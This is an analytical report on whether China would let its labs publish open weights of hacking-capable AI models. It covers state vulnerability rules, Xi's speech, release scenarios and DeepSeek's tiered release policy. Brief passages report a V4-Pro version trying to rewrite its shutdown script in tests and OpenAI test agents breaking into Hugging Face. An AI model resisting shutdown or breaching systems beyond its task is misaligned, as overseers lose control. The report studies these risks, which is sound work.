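Cary and Del Rosso's report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes what happens to the flaws after companies report them. MIIT must share them with the police and with China's national centre for responding to cyberattacks. The centre passes information to partner organisations, including a contractor for the Chinese military and a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. In an interview with The Record, Cary compares the system to requiring American companies to report flaws to the government's cyber-defence agency, and then having the CIA and the NSA work with that agency on its database.

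The Ministry of State Security also runs its own vulnerability database, to which 151 security companies contributed in 2023. Cary and Del Rosso calculate from the membership requirements that these companies employ at least 1,190 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year, at least 141 of them critical.

Public disclosure fell after the rules took effect. China's database of flaws in industrial control systems, which run equipment such as factory machinery, published a few hundred a year from 2018 to 2020 but ten in 2022. Microsoft also saw Chinese groups using more previously unknown flaws in their attacks and thought the rules were a likely cause.

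This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't show that any particular flaw passed from a company's report to an attack. Nobody outside the system can see which reports the intelligence services read, and only Chinese nationals can access MIIT's platform. The figure of 1,955 comes from membership requirements, which some companies may not meet. The drop in publication could be partly due to flaws being held back until they were fixed, though Cary and Del Rosso think the missing flaws should then have appeared later. Microsoft had less than a year of data when it named the rules as a likely cause.

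*Dragon tails*, also from the Atlantic Council, looked at how many flaws researchers reported to software makers and open-source projects. It found an effect under some circumstances, but one "not as large, consistent, or discernible" as one might expect. The two reports are compatible, since the state could get early access to flaws without greatly reducing the number that reach the companies that fix them, which would give it a head start over defenders but not exclusive knowledge.

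### The Manus order

Beijing's best-known direct intervention in an AI company concerned the sale of Manus, which makes AI agents built on American models such as Anthropic's Claude. Manus moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore in mid-2025, and that December Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion. Chinese officials reviewed the deal under rules on technology exports and overseas investment, and barred Manus's co-founders from leaving the country.

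On 27 April 2026 the foreign investment review body ordered the parties to withdraw from the deal, in a single line that cited only "laws and regulations". Meta said it had complied with the law, and it had already promised to end Manus's operations in China. Sun calls this the clearest case of a company's attempt to leave China's AI system ending in "a state veto".

Manus had far fewer ties to the Chinese state than most AI companies and had already left the country, so Beijing could presumably do at least as much to a lab in Beijing or Hangzhou. The order also shows that officials don't need to explain themselves in public. But they were stopping a foreign company from acquiring a Chinese team and its technology, which is different from stopping a public release. Officials also had four months between the announcement and the order, and could still undo the deal after that time, which they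 couldn't do with published weights.

Travel restrictions are an older tool. Sun notes that Chinese authorities have used them for years against executives in many industries, and that most cases never become public. Under the secrecy law, staff in jobs involving state secrets need permission to go abroad, and they remain restricted for a time after leaving. If a lab did classified work, its engineers could come under these rules. The restrictions would keep knowledge in China but wouldn't stop someone at the lab from uploading a file.

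The state also has gentler ways to influence a lab. Several cities pay part of AI companies' computing bills. One Beijing development zone reimburses up to 20 million yuan per company and pays a larger share if the company uses Chinese chips. State funds have also invested in DeepSeek, which had raised about 50 billion yuan by July, according to ChinaTalk. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, personally contributed 20 billion yuan of that to keep control. Such influence may be enough to delay a release without a formal order.

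### Would the state keep a strong model for itself?

The contest halt and the reporting rules suggest a reason to withhold. An unknown flaw is valuable to a spy only until somebody fixes it. If a Chinese lab publishes a model that is very good at finding flaws, defenders everywhere can use it on their own software, and they will fix some of the flaws that Chinese agencies exploit. China wouldn't let its researchers reveal a few flaws in Vancouver, so it should be even less willing to let a lab publish a model that finds thousands. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic and its partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in under two months. That is about five times the yearly minimum that Cary and Del Rosso calculate for the state security database, though the two counts use different standards.

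China's past choices support this argument. BuzzFeed News reported that an analyst who followed China saw it moving toward hoarding flaws, whereas the NSA said it told companies about roughly 90% of those its researchers found. Benincasa argues in War on the Rocks that China relies on a fairly small group of elite civilian hackers to find flaws in American systems. A model that could do some of their work would therefore be worth a lot to the security services.

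The state already requires private companies to report the software flaws they find to MIIT. Reporting a flaw is a small burden, but a company that withheld its best model could lose customers, investors and staff. Because private companies need to make money from the models they build, the state would have to compensate them or force them to comply.

Publishing a Chinese model would expose fewer of the state's secret software flaws if defenders already had similar tools. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese agency holds 100 such flaws. If defenders had nothing comparable, a published Chinese model might lead them to fix 60. But if they had already fixed 70 with American models, and the Chinese model found a third of the remaining 30, the agency would lose only 10 by its publication. American companies have been repairing their software with Mythos since April 2026, so the second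 case is closer to the truth, at least for widely used Western software. The agency would lose more if the Chinese model found different flaws from the American ones, or if many of the agency's targets were organisations that can't get access to the American models.

China has several strong labs, which also weakens the case for withholding. Zhang draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that Beijing could take one lab's model for itself and leave the others to compete with American companies. But that would give the state an advantage only until another lab published a model of similar strength. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, so the advantage might last only a few months unless officials held back every leading lab.

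After a lab publishes a model, state agencies can still run the same weights as everyone else, and they can train a private version on software flaws that nobody else knows about. If China is short of skilled hackers, a public model helps as much as a secret one. Ottinger doubts that the state is short of hacking tools, since it has collected unknown flaws for years and often decides that using them isn't worth the risk of a backlash.

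The state does lose exclusive use of a model once the lab publishes it. A few months of exclusive use would let state agencies search foreign software for vulnerabilities before defenders could search it with the same model. This supports delaying publication better than refusing it permanently. A delay would also be easier to impose, because the company could still expect to publish eventually. But officials would have to know before the upload that the model was unusually good at hacking, and no published rule requires the lab to find out.

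## How Beijing weighs cyber risk against open release

Chinese officials have plenty of ways to stop a lab from publishing a model. Whether they will stop one that can hack depends on how they judge the risk, and anyone who predicts that they will is assuming four things:

1. China's leaders see such models as a serious danger to China.
2. Officials can recognise a dangerous model before its weights are public.
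3. They expect publication to do China more harm than good.
4. They can't reduce the danger enough with a milder measure.

The prediction holds only if all four conditions are met. An official who is very worried about hacking will still allow a model's release if nobody notices what it can do, or if removing some of its training data seems to reduce the risk enough.

### What Xi Jinping said in July 2026

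Xi gave a rare public speech on AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he made four observations about how countries should handle AI. In the first, on growth, he urged them to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". In the second, he said AI must be "secure and controllable" and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. He did not mention model weights, hacking or Mythos.

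Xi said in Chinese that China gives development and security equal weight (发展和安全并重). The official English version omits this balance and says only that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development".

Quartz (2026) reported that Xi had presented China as the leading advocate of open-source AI in a speech. Webster thinks it is a mistake to read the speech as unconditional support for open weights. Its phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 government plan, where it meant sharing technology in general. Xi has paired development with security since 2014, and China's rules on generative AI also pair the two. Webster concludes that the government wants both and hasn't decided how to balance them.

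Several specialists in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on the conference, paid more attention to what Xi said about risk. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thought he wasn't ready to give up open source, but she expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies can publish. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group noticed that Xi discussed safety prominently, whereas Chinese leaders had usually left it to the end. Rebecca Arcesati of the research institute MERICS pointed to Xi's first known warning about losing control of AI specifically. But she couldn't tell whether the export limits then under discussion came from that worry or from a wish to keep Chinese know-how at home.

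Jordan Schneider, who trusts Xi's speech least, compares it in ChinaTalk to Xi's 2017 Davos speech, which presented China as open for business shortly before Beijing put economic pressure on South Korea. Lily Ottinger thinks Xi may have been speaking to the Chinese researchers in the audience, who remember the crackdown on the technology billionaire Jack Ma and wonder if they are next.

Xi endorsed both aims without saying which should take priority when they conflict, so people could draw opposite conclusions. He also opposed "overstretching" national security in AI, presumably a complaint about American chip controls. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University similarly says in AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) that China fears others will use security to hold back its technology. These complaints would make it a little awkward, though hardly impossible,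 for Beijing to ban its own models on security grounds. The October draft is better evidence of what officials want than the speech is. In it, MOFCOM proposed controls on the largest models and promised automatic licensing for open source, which fits Webster's reading well.

### Chinese alarm about Mythos

Chinese analysts began to worry about Mythos within days of Anthropic's announcement. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translates a warning from analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC. They wrote that Chinese banks, hospitals, energy companies and government services depend on open-source software in which Mythos had already found serious flaws. Chinese companies, shut out of Project Glasswing, had to find and fix the flaws on their own. A Chinese security researcher using the pseudonym Wen'an thought Mythos mattered mostly because it lowered the skill needed for an attack.

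Regulators were paying attention to the risk by June. Trivium China's *Tsinghua and the regulators huddle over Mythos' threat to finance* (2026) reports that nearly 100 people from regulators, banks, brokerages and technology firms attended a seminar on the danger Mythos poses to the financial system.

Beijing apparently wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos model. A representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic for it at an unofficial meeting in Singapore, and Anthropic refused, according to a New York Times report summarised in Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*. American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. In August, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that Chinese officials saw Mythos as a possible offensive weapon and resented being denied even ordinary use of it, according to The Next Web's *China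 champions open AI to the world*.

The clearest public statement came from Chen Yixin, who runs the Ministry of State Security, in an article published in September in the journal of the internet regulator, the CAC (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). He named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and warned that abilities like theirs sharply reduce the cost and difficulty of attacks on China's critical infrastructure. He didn't claim that anyone had used either model against China.

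That same month, AFP reported that a small team of programmers in California had used AI to build a worm, a program that spreads by itself. The programmers said it could easily compromise millions of accounts on WeChat, the app that much of China uses for messages and payments. Kevin Xu, who runs an American technology fund, told AFP that hacking by unsupervised AI agents would be among the Chinese government's biggest concerns.

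Chinese leaders almost certainly take AI hacking seriously, but it is less clear that they fear Chinese open models. Nearly all of their alarm concerned American models that China couldn't use, and an official who fears Mythos might want Chinese banks and power companies to have a similar model as soon as possible. Publishing the weights of a Chinese equivalent would give them one. Chen Yixin even criticised "closed-source ecosystems" in the same article. But staged access would serve Chinese defenders better than open release, because they would get the model before foreign attackers did.

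Some of the complaints may also have had a diplomatic purpose. The Bloomberg report appeared about a month before Xi's planned visit to the United States, when officials had a reason to raise Mythos as a grievance.

### Recognising a dangerous model in time

China's industry ministry had started work on a new AI safety benchmark by July, but none of its six dimensions measures whether a model can break into a network. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, lists the dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Testers will try to trick models into ignoring their safeguards. A model could still score well on all six dimensions while being very good at hacking.

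A government that tests models for hacking ability can still misjudge them. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) argues that without reliable measures of dangerous abilities, officials will get some decisions wrong, and an open model approved by mistake will spread around the world.

Outside testers can't be relied on to catch such a mistake in time. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). News of the result came out at the end of October, at least six weeks after the weights became available to download.

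Officials may not need a public benchmark, though. Labs often offer hosted access to a model before they publish its weights, and American and British testers used that time to measure Kimi K3's hacking ability. Chinese security agencies could have done the same without telling anyone. They have the skills and could presumably get better access from Moonshot than two foreign governments did.

Ottinger points out in ChinaTalk that everyone with the expertise to brief the government has a stake in the AI race. That gives them a reason not to warn officials, since a lab that reports an unusually dangerous model may have to delay releasing it and earning money from it. Companies can also exaggerate. The security company Qihoo 360 has tried to convince people that it has a Mythos-class product and has limited it to a few users, which Schneider finds funny. Officials would have to test the models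 to know which companies to believe.

### What the state gains from openness

Xi discussed open source under the topic of growth and described China as a provider of "international public goods" in AI. He offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and promised to help 30 countries use a Chinese AI system for weather warnings. Schaefer thinks the popularity of Chinese open models gives Beijing a once-in-a-generation chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, because there are few cheap, open American alternatives.

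State media have also used American accidents to promote open models. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Xinhua's *AI '통제 이탈' 논란 속...中 오픈웨이트 모델 존재감 부상* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part, and that OpenAI then used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the break-in. The article also says that the American legal technology company Harvey built a model on Kimi K3, and that on 25 August open-weight models, led by Chinese ones, handled 54% of the text passing through a service that the American company Vercel runs for developers. One company's traffic on one day is weak evidence about the world market, but Beijing would give up this kind of success by closing its models.

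An open model comparable to Mythos could bring even more goodwill. Aqib Zakaria notes that many users dislike the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, so a Chinese model without them would be very good publicity if nothing went wrong.

Most of these benefits don't require China to publish its most dangerous model. A country that wants weather warnings doesn't need a model that writes exploits, and a law firm can build on last year's weights. Beijing could hold back only the best model for a few months and keep much of the goodwill. The loser would mainly be the lab, which would get less publicity. Irene Zhang adds that Kimi K3 is more expensive to use than earlier Chinese models, which makes it less attractive to the poorer countries Xi was courting.

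### Webster's case against a crackdown

Webster doubts that better hacking ability alone will lead Beijing to ban open releases. Officials could have stopped DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so Webster, writing in August, infers that they didn't consider the risk of those models unacceptable. That inference holds only if officials had examined what the models could do. The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November is stronger evidence for Webster's view, because by then the spy chief had published a warning and MOFCOM required companies to register exports in advance.

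China was also already vulnerable to American hackers, so Webster finds it hard to say what new capability would change how Beijing sees the danger. Schneider replies that the National Security Agency doesn't put what it steals online, but a criminal or an activist might, and some people have a few million dollars and a grudge against the Chinese government. Zhang mentions the scam gangs in Myanmar, which want Chinese citizens' personal data. An openly released Chinese model would help these groups much more than it would help American spies, who can already use American models.

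Webster would reply that a model is useless without skill and computing power. Anthropic had a team of experts and enormous resources when it used Mythos to find so many flaws. By this argument, Beijing should worry only about attackers who have the skill, money and motive to attack China and are missing just a better model. Webster isn't sure any such attackers exist.

Recent evidence suggests that expertise is less of an obstacle for attackers than it seemed. Martin describes an Anthropic report on a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. This is weak evidence, because students can be excellent hackers, but they were not a state agency with a large budget. Computing power is also a smaller obstacle than it sounds. The most capable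 models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, but an attacker can rent it by the day for far less. Cloud companies could refuse to rent to hackers they recognised.

Webster thinks Beijing is unlikely to intervene out of fear that dissidents will use open models against the Communist Party, though some people expect it to. Anyone trying to reach a large Chinese audience has to get past identity checks and surveillance, and Chinese models have some political restrictions trained into their weights.

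Webster's last argument is that China is a follower. American companies will probably run into serious dangers first, and Chinese officials can then block or change the next open release. Mythos was a good test of this, because it gave Beijing a clear warning:

| Date | Months after Mythos Preview | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2026 | 0 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
| June 2026 | About 2 | Chinese officials start talks with AI companies |
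| Mid-September 2026 | About 5 | GLM-5.3's weights are public |
| 16 October 2026 | About 6 | MOFCOM requires registration and proposes new controls |
| November 2026 | About 7 | Moonshot publishes Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights |
| April to October 2027 | 12 to 18 | Final export catalogue, if it takes as long as earlier ones |

The first Chinese model near Mythos's level was public a month before the registration rule existed, and the second will probably have been public for at least five months before the final catalogue appears. If Chinese models' lag in hacking ability fell to three months, roughly their lag in general ability, officials on the same schedule would have got no further than talks by the time the models caught up. Lawfare predicted in the summer that open-weight models would soon be capable of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. A short lag would matter less if Beijing relied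 on phone calls instead of rules, because calls are much faster.

American experience may also not reveal the danger that matters most to Beijing, because nobody in the United States has yet published the weights of a model as good at hacking as Mythos. If such a release leads to a disaster, the model is likely to be Chinese, and China will have had no earlier case to learn from.

### Milder measures and ChinaTalk's three scenarios

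Webster mentions two options between a ban and doing nothing, which are keeping dangerous material out of the training data and training a model to refuse harmful requests. Moonshot removed data about hacking when it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability in New Kimi Model* (2026). The model still did about as well as Mythos 5 in British government tests, so the measure evidently left it with a lot of hacking ability. But officials in Beijing will stop at a milder measure if they believe it is enough, whether or not they are right.

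State media coverage suggests that Beijing is comfortable with this approach. After the first companies registered under the new export rules, an account linked to the state broadcaster said that AI companies could continue commercialising their models "as usual", Stan reports. In December the state-run Global Times praised companies for tightening their own release rules. Liu Wei, an academic in Beijing, told the paper that the tightening was "not an abandonment of open sourcing", Ma reports.

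Analysts who expected more intervention were often thinking of the American example. Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) in July that China might make the same calculation as the United States and decide that such models were too dangerous to release, especially as open weights. But Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview voluntarily, and the US government's later controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted less than three weeks. If the Chinese government followed the American example, it might well allow a version with safeguards.

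ChinaTalk imagined three outcomes for GLM 6, a fictional Z.ai model as capable as Mythos:

- **Free release.** Z.ai publishes the weights within hours of announcing the model, and security researchers discover its hacking ability a few days later. Beijing accepts the damage but starts checking later models for hacking ability.
- **A Chinese Glasswing.** Z.ai tests the model, finds that it is dangerous and takes it to the CAC. Ministries and state companies such as the power utility State Grid use it to repair their systems, while the Ministry of State Security looks for flaws to exploit abroad. Months later the public gets hosted access and a weakened open version.
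- **Nationalisation.** The government gets the model before anyone else and keeps the full version. Z.ai receives a lucrative contract and releases a weakened version, and the researchers who work for the state surrender their passports.

On average, the four writers gave free release a 32.5% chance, staged access 45% and state control 22.5%, which puts the chance of some form of withholding at about two in three.

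A Chinese Glasswing would have problems that the American one didn't. Alibaba and Tencent train their own models, so Z.ai would be giving its best work to competitors. A start-up short of cash would also lose income for every week of delay. Ottinger expects officials to keep evaluating the model because nobody wants to be blamed if something goes wrong after release. In the scenario, they agree to release it only once American models are far enough ahead.

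Zhang thinks secrecy is the most likely outcome and points to China's nuclear and satellite programmes, which the state kept highly classified for years. A model is easier to hide than a factory, since outsiders can't tell from satellite pictures what the chips in a data centre are doing. Staff are harder to hide, because China has few star AI researchers, they know each other well, and many have worked abroad. Schneider doubts that Xi would go so far, because the technology crackdown of recent years taught Xi that the state can't produce such breakthroughs by itself.

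Kimi K3.1 Pro's release looks most like the first scenario, except that it also involved registration and some missing training data. The CAC published a new AI governance framework in September, but Martin notes that it is guidance, not law. If the third scenario has happened, there may be no public evidence of it.

### Incidents that could change the policy

The two sides disagree less about what might happen after a disaster. Most of them think that a bad enough incident could make Beijing restrict its best open models, though they have different incidents in mind:

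| Who | What could change Beijing's mind | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Webster | The world blames a Chinese model for a cyber catastrophe, or someone shows that a model can help create a new pathogen | Blocking the most advanced releases, or requiring specific safeguards |
| Schneider | Hackers publish embarrassing Chinese state secrets | A harder line on openness |
| Ottinger | A cyberattack shuts down a Chinese-built nuclear reactor abroad, for example in Pakistan | A crisis for China's reputation |
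| Zakaria | Attacks on poorly defended state companies follow an open release | Stricter licensing, or a crackdown on the industry |
| Zhang | Officials learn that a model is far better than earlier ones, without any incident | The state takes the model for itself |

Webster compares the possible damage to China's reputation with the accusations it faced over Covid. Schneider's example also has a precedent in the New York Times's 2012 reporting on the wealth of Chinese leaders' families. Schneider says the coverage changed how officials thought about letting people in China read foreign news.

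Beijing might not learn that a cyberattack used a Chinese model. A hacker who runs downloaded weights on private machines leaves no logs with the developer, and exploits written by different models can look much alike. After a serious attack, officials could therefore improve their defences without connecting the attack to open weights. They could also face accusations over an attack that did not involve a Chinese model.

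Demonstrating an attack doesn't seem to be enough to make Beijing restrict open release. The WeChat worm threatened an app that hundreds of millions of Chinese people rely on, yet a month later MOFCOM promised automatic licensing for open-source AI. The programmers hadn't released the worm, and a man in Shanghai told AFP that finding the flaw might be "a good thing" because it could now be fixed. An attack that emptied people's accounts would be much harder to see as a good thing.

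## DeepSeek's rules for deciding which weights to release

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek announced a rule requiring itself to test a model's hacking ability before publishing the weights, which no published Chinese rule requires labs to do. In a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk, the company explained when it will publish weights and when it will keep them private. DeepSeek wrote that it still believes in open weights and doesn't regard openness itself as the danger.

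As written, DeepSeek's policy is stricter than anything the Chinese state has published about open weights. But it would still let DeepSeek publish a model almost as good at hacking as Claude Mythos 5 if another company had already published a better one.

The summary's status is a little uncertain. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the news site Guancha (观察者网), reports that DeepSeek had removed the file from its website by 4 December, though other people had saved copies. Later coverage still treated the policy as current.

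### Two channels and three levels

DeepSeek approves hosted access and open weights separately, because the filters on its servers don't come with a download. For both, it looks at four risks:

- **Cyberattacks:** the model could carry out attacks on a large scale.
- **Chemical and biological weapons:** the model could make them easier to design, obtain or use.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could persuade or deceive large numbers of people, or a few very influential ones.
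- **Loss of control:** people could no longer reliably steer, change or shut down the model.

Evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in the release channel reduce the risk enough. DeepSeek distinguishes between a model that can deceive people and one that is inclined to (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). That distinction is less reassuring for hacking, where the usual worry is that a person will deliberately ask the model to attack something.

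DeepSeek then gives the model a level in each area by comparing it with other companies' models. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes the levels most fully.

| Level | How the model compares in that area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | An ordinary evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but weaker than the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, safeguards, tests without server-side filters, and approval by the ethics committee |
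| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a sufficient safety margin, recorded internally, and approval by the ethics committee |

A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek considers unacceptable, and the analysis estimates how far the model is from it. At L2, DeepSeek must also prefer safeguards that keep working after people download the model, and consider releasing it in stages. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

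程 lists the tests without filters as a condition for L2, whereas TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes them as required for every model DeepSeek might publish. TechNode's version makes more sense, since DeepSeek would learn little from a filtered test about what people could do with a downloaded model.

A provider's filters can greatly reduce a model's unsafe behaviour. DeepSeek commissioned the safety organisation Concordia AI to evaluate a version of V4-Pro. In one test, ChinaTechNews reports, the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. That test concerned loss of control, but filters also matter for hacking.

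A model trained to refuse hacking requests may still refuse them in the unfiltered test, but an attacker could undo that training by fine-tuning. The published descriptions don't mention a test on a model whose refusals DeepSeek has trained away. Without such a test, the company could underestimate what a determined attacker could do with the model.

### Two models, two decisions

DeepSeek rates each risk area separately and ignores the model's overall ranking (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*). Two imaginary models illustrate this. One, the specialist, is mediocre overall but as good at hacking as the best closed model. The other, the all-rounder, is slightly better than the best open model at everything. Their scores are invented, and a higher score means more dangerous ability.

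| Risk area | Best open model | Best closed model | Specialist | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 80 | 80 (L3) | 62 (L2) |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 55 | 75 | 40 (L1) | 57 (L2) |
| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 70 | 45 (L1) | 52 (L2) |
| Loss of control | 50 | 65 | 40 (L1) | 52 (L2) |
| Average | 53.8 | 72.5 | 51.3 | 55.8 |

The specialist has the lower average but faces the stricter rule, because one L3 rating is enough to trigger it.

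DeepSeek would probably release the all-rounder's weights. It would first do a red-line analysis, perhaps remove some training data about attacks, and offer the model through its API for a few weeks to look for problems. The committee would then have to approve the release. It could reasonably decide that a model scoring 62 for hacking adds little danger, since anyone can already download one that scores 60.

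DeepSeek could approve the specialist for hosted access, with filters that block requests for exploits. To publish the weights, the company would have to show that the model was well short of a red line. Suppose that line is the ability to break into a well-defended company network without expert help, and the specialist does this in a third of its attempts. It would then have no safety margin, and DeepSeek would have to keep the weights private. The company could retrain the model with less material on hacking. If its score fell to 70, it would be an L2 model and could go to the committee on easier terms.

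L3 doesn't always rule out release. If the specialist could only break into small, badly defended networks, DeepSeek might find the margin sufficient and publish the model. DeepSeek uses the levels to decide how much evidence it needs and the red lines to decide whether the model is too dangerous.

### When another company publishes first

The same weights can get a lower rating later, without any change to the model. Suppose DeepSeek waits and rates both models for hacking again:

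| What has happened | Best open model | Best closed model | Specialist (80) | All-rounder (62) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60 | 80 | L3 | L2 |
| An American company releases a stronger closed model | 60 | 90 | L2 | L2 |
| A Chinese rival also publishes stronger weights | 85 | 90 | L1 | L1 |

By the end, DeepSeek could publish the specialist model after an ordinary evaluation, even though it is as good at hacking as it was when its weights had to stay private.

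A model could move from L3 to L2 within months. If DeepSeek counted Mythos Preview, a model equal to it would have been at L3 in April 2026. By mid-October, it would have been at L2 on Epoch AI's hacking index, because newer closed models had passed it while GLM-5.3, the best open model, was still slightly behind it. The policy itself would have delayed release by around six months at most, though the committee could still have decided to wait longer.

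A good argument for a relative standard is that if attackers can already download a better model, keeping a slightly worse one private protects almost nobody and deprives everyone else of a useful tool. DeepSeek's evaluators also have to estimate how much a release adds to the risk from what people can already do. That should be close to zero for a model that is worse than a free alternative in every way.

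But a model that is worse at hacking can still make attacks easier if it is cheaper to run. In the British government's tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro was weaker than GLM-5.2 but far cheaper per attempt. On ability alone, V4-Pro would have been rated L1 if DeepSeek had released it after GLM-5.2. Yet a criminal who wanted to attack many badly defended companies might well have preferred it. The L1 rating doesn't account for cost, though DeepSeek could still consider it, because the company says it will stop any release whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

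Another problem is that small improvements add up. If each new open model scores 2 points higher on hacking than the last, ten releases raise the score from 60 to 80, though each might look harmless compared with the one before. DeepSeek's evaluators must also record a model's "cumulative contribution", presumably to catch this. That will work only if someone is willing to stop the eighth or ninth model because of the total increase, even when its own improvement looks no worse than the earlier ones.

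The standard also works only if DeepSeek can tell which model is better. Suppose the best open model completes a simulated attack 30% of the time and DeepSeek's new model does so 40% of the time. If each gets ten attempts, the new model will complete fewer than the open model about a quarter of the time, and DeepSeek could wrongly put it at L1. With a hundred attempts each, the chance of that mistake falls to about 6%. Long attacks are slow and expensive to run, so a company in a hurry has a reason to run only ten.

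For now, the relative standard gives DeepSeek a lot of freedom, because it mainly restricts models that would surpass the best open ones. The strongest open model for hacking in early December was probably Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A DeepSeek model slightly weaker than Kimi at hacking would be at L1 for cyberattacks, and if it was also at L1 in the other areas, DeepSeek could publish it without a red-line analysis.

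If every Chinese lab adopted the same rule, open models might advance more slowly, because whichever lab wanted to go first would need a red-line analysis and its committee's approval. But a single lab with looser rules could lower the ratings of every other lab's models by publishing a stronger one.

### Do restricted American models count?

DeepSeek's L3 threshold depends on which closed models it uses for comparison. 赵 describes them as the world's leading models behind controlled interfaces, and 刘 describes them as frontier models in controlled channels. Either description could include a restricted model such as Mythos 5. ChinaTechNews describes them as leading closed models "accessible via API", which sounds more like models that any customer can pay to use.

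Leaving out the restricted models would make the policy stricter, which is the opposite of what one might expect. Suppose the best open model scores 60 for hacking and DeepSeek has a new model that scores 75:

| Closed model used for comparison | Its hacking score | Level of DeepSeek's model |
|---|---|---|
| A restricted model such as Mythos 5 | 80 | L2 |
| The best public model, with its safeguards off | 72 | L3 |
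| The best public model, with its safeguards on | 50 | L3 |

A DeepSeek employee who wanted to publish the model would therefore want Mythos 5 to count. DeepSeek probably can't run its own tests on Mythos 5, but it could use results published by Anthropic or the British government's testers.

Testing public American models is also difficult because their safeguards would hide part of their hacking ability from DeepSeek. In the last row of the table, the closed model scores lower than the best open one. Every model that matched the best open model would then be at L3, and L2 would no longer exist. DeepSeek presumably doesn't intend that, so it would have to rely on other people's figures or estimate what the closed model could do without its filters.

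The threshold also depends on how fast American companies improve their models. 刘 reports that Anthropic has postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027 for safety reasons. If DeepSeek's models keep improving while the American models don't, DeepSeek will reach L3 sooner. An American slowdown would therefore make DeepSeek's rule stricter, at least until DeepSeek changed it or found the safety margin it needed.

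### How far the policy binds DeepSeek

DeepSeek chooses the tests, the models for comparison and the people who judge the results. ChinaTechNews reports that the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and hasn't promised to publish its full safety analyses. DeepSeek could therefore release an L3 model with a safety margin that nobody outside the company has examined.

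The AI ethics committee has to approve the weights of any model at L2 or above. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may invite outside experts. DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that manage releases. That should help keep the scores unbiased, but the committee that makes the final decision includes people who build and sell the models.

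No outside body enforces these rules. 刘 doubts that companies will reliably follow their own safety rules when money is at stake, and money is at stake in a flagship release. DeepSeek can also amend the policy, and the committee reviews major changes.

The most useful check is the model card, which DeepSeek promises to publish with every general-purpose model. The card must confirm that the company evaluated the model under the policy, summarise the results, including any from outside testers, and give the reasons for the release. Outsiders can then test the weights themselves. If DeepSeek treated a model as L1 for hacking but British testers found it ahead of every other open model, the company would need to justify its rating.

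That check comes too late to stop a bad release, because people will already have copies of the weights. It also reveals little about withholding. DeepSeek needs no card for a model it never releases, and if it offers only hosted access, the card has to justify that release but not necessarily the decision to keep the weights private.

DeepSeek may have removed the file from its website to correct a mistake, or because it had second thoughts, possibly after a call from an official. The company can follow an internal policy without publishing a summary of it, but outsiders can hardly hold it to promises it no longer displays. The next model card will therefore be better evidence of whether the policy is in use.

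### Other Chinese safety commitments

DeepSeek took its red lines from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* 2.0, which Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. 观察者网 reports that there are five red lines across the four risk areas, and that evaluators consider where someone would use the model, who might misuse it, and what it would enable them to do. The same hacking ability could therefore be acceptable if it only threatened a neglected test server, but unacceptable if it let a small criminal gang into a power company's network.

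Concordia helped write the red lines, evaluated V4-Pro on DeepSeek's commission, and worked with Z.ai on a separate framework for open-weight models. It knows the subject well, but if the red lines are in the wrong place, its evaluation is unlikely to reveal that. British, American or other Chinese testers would be more independent.

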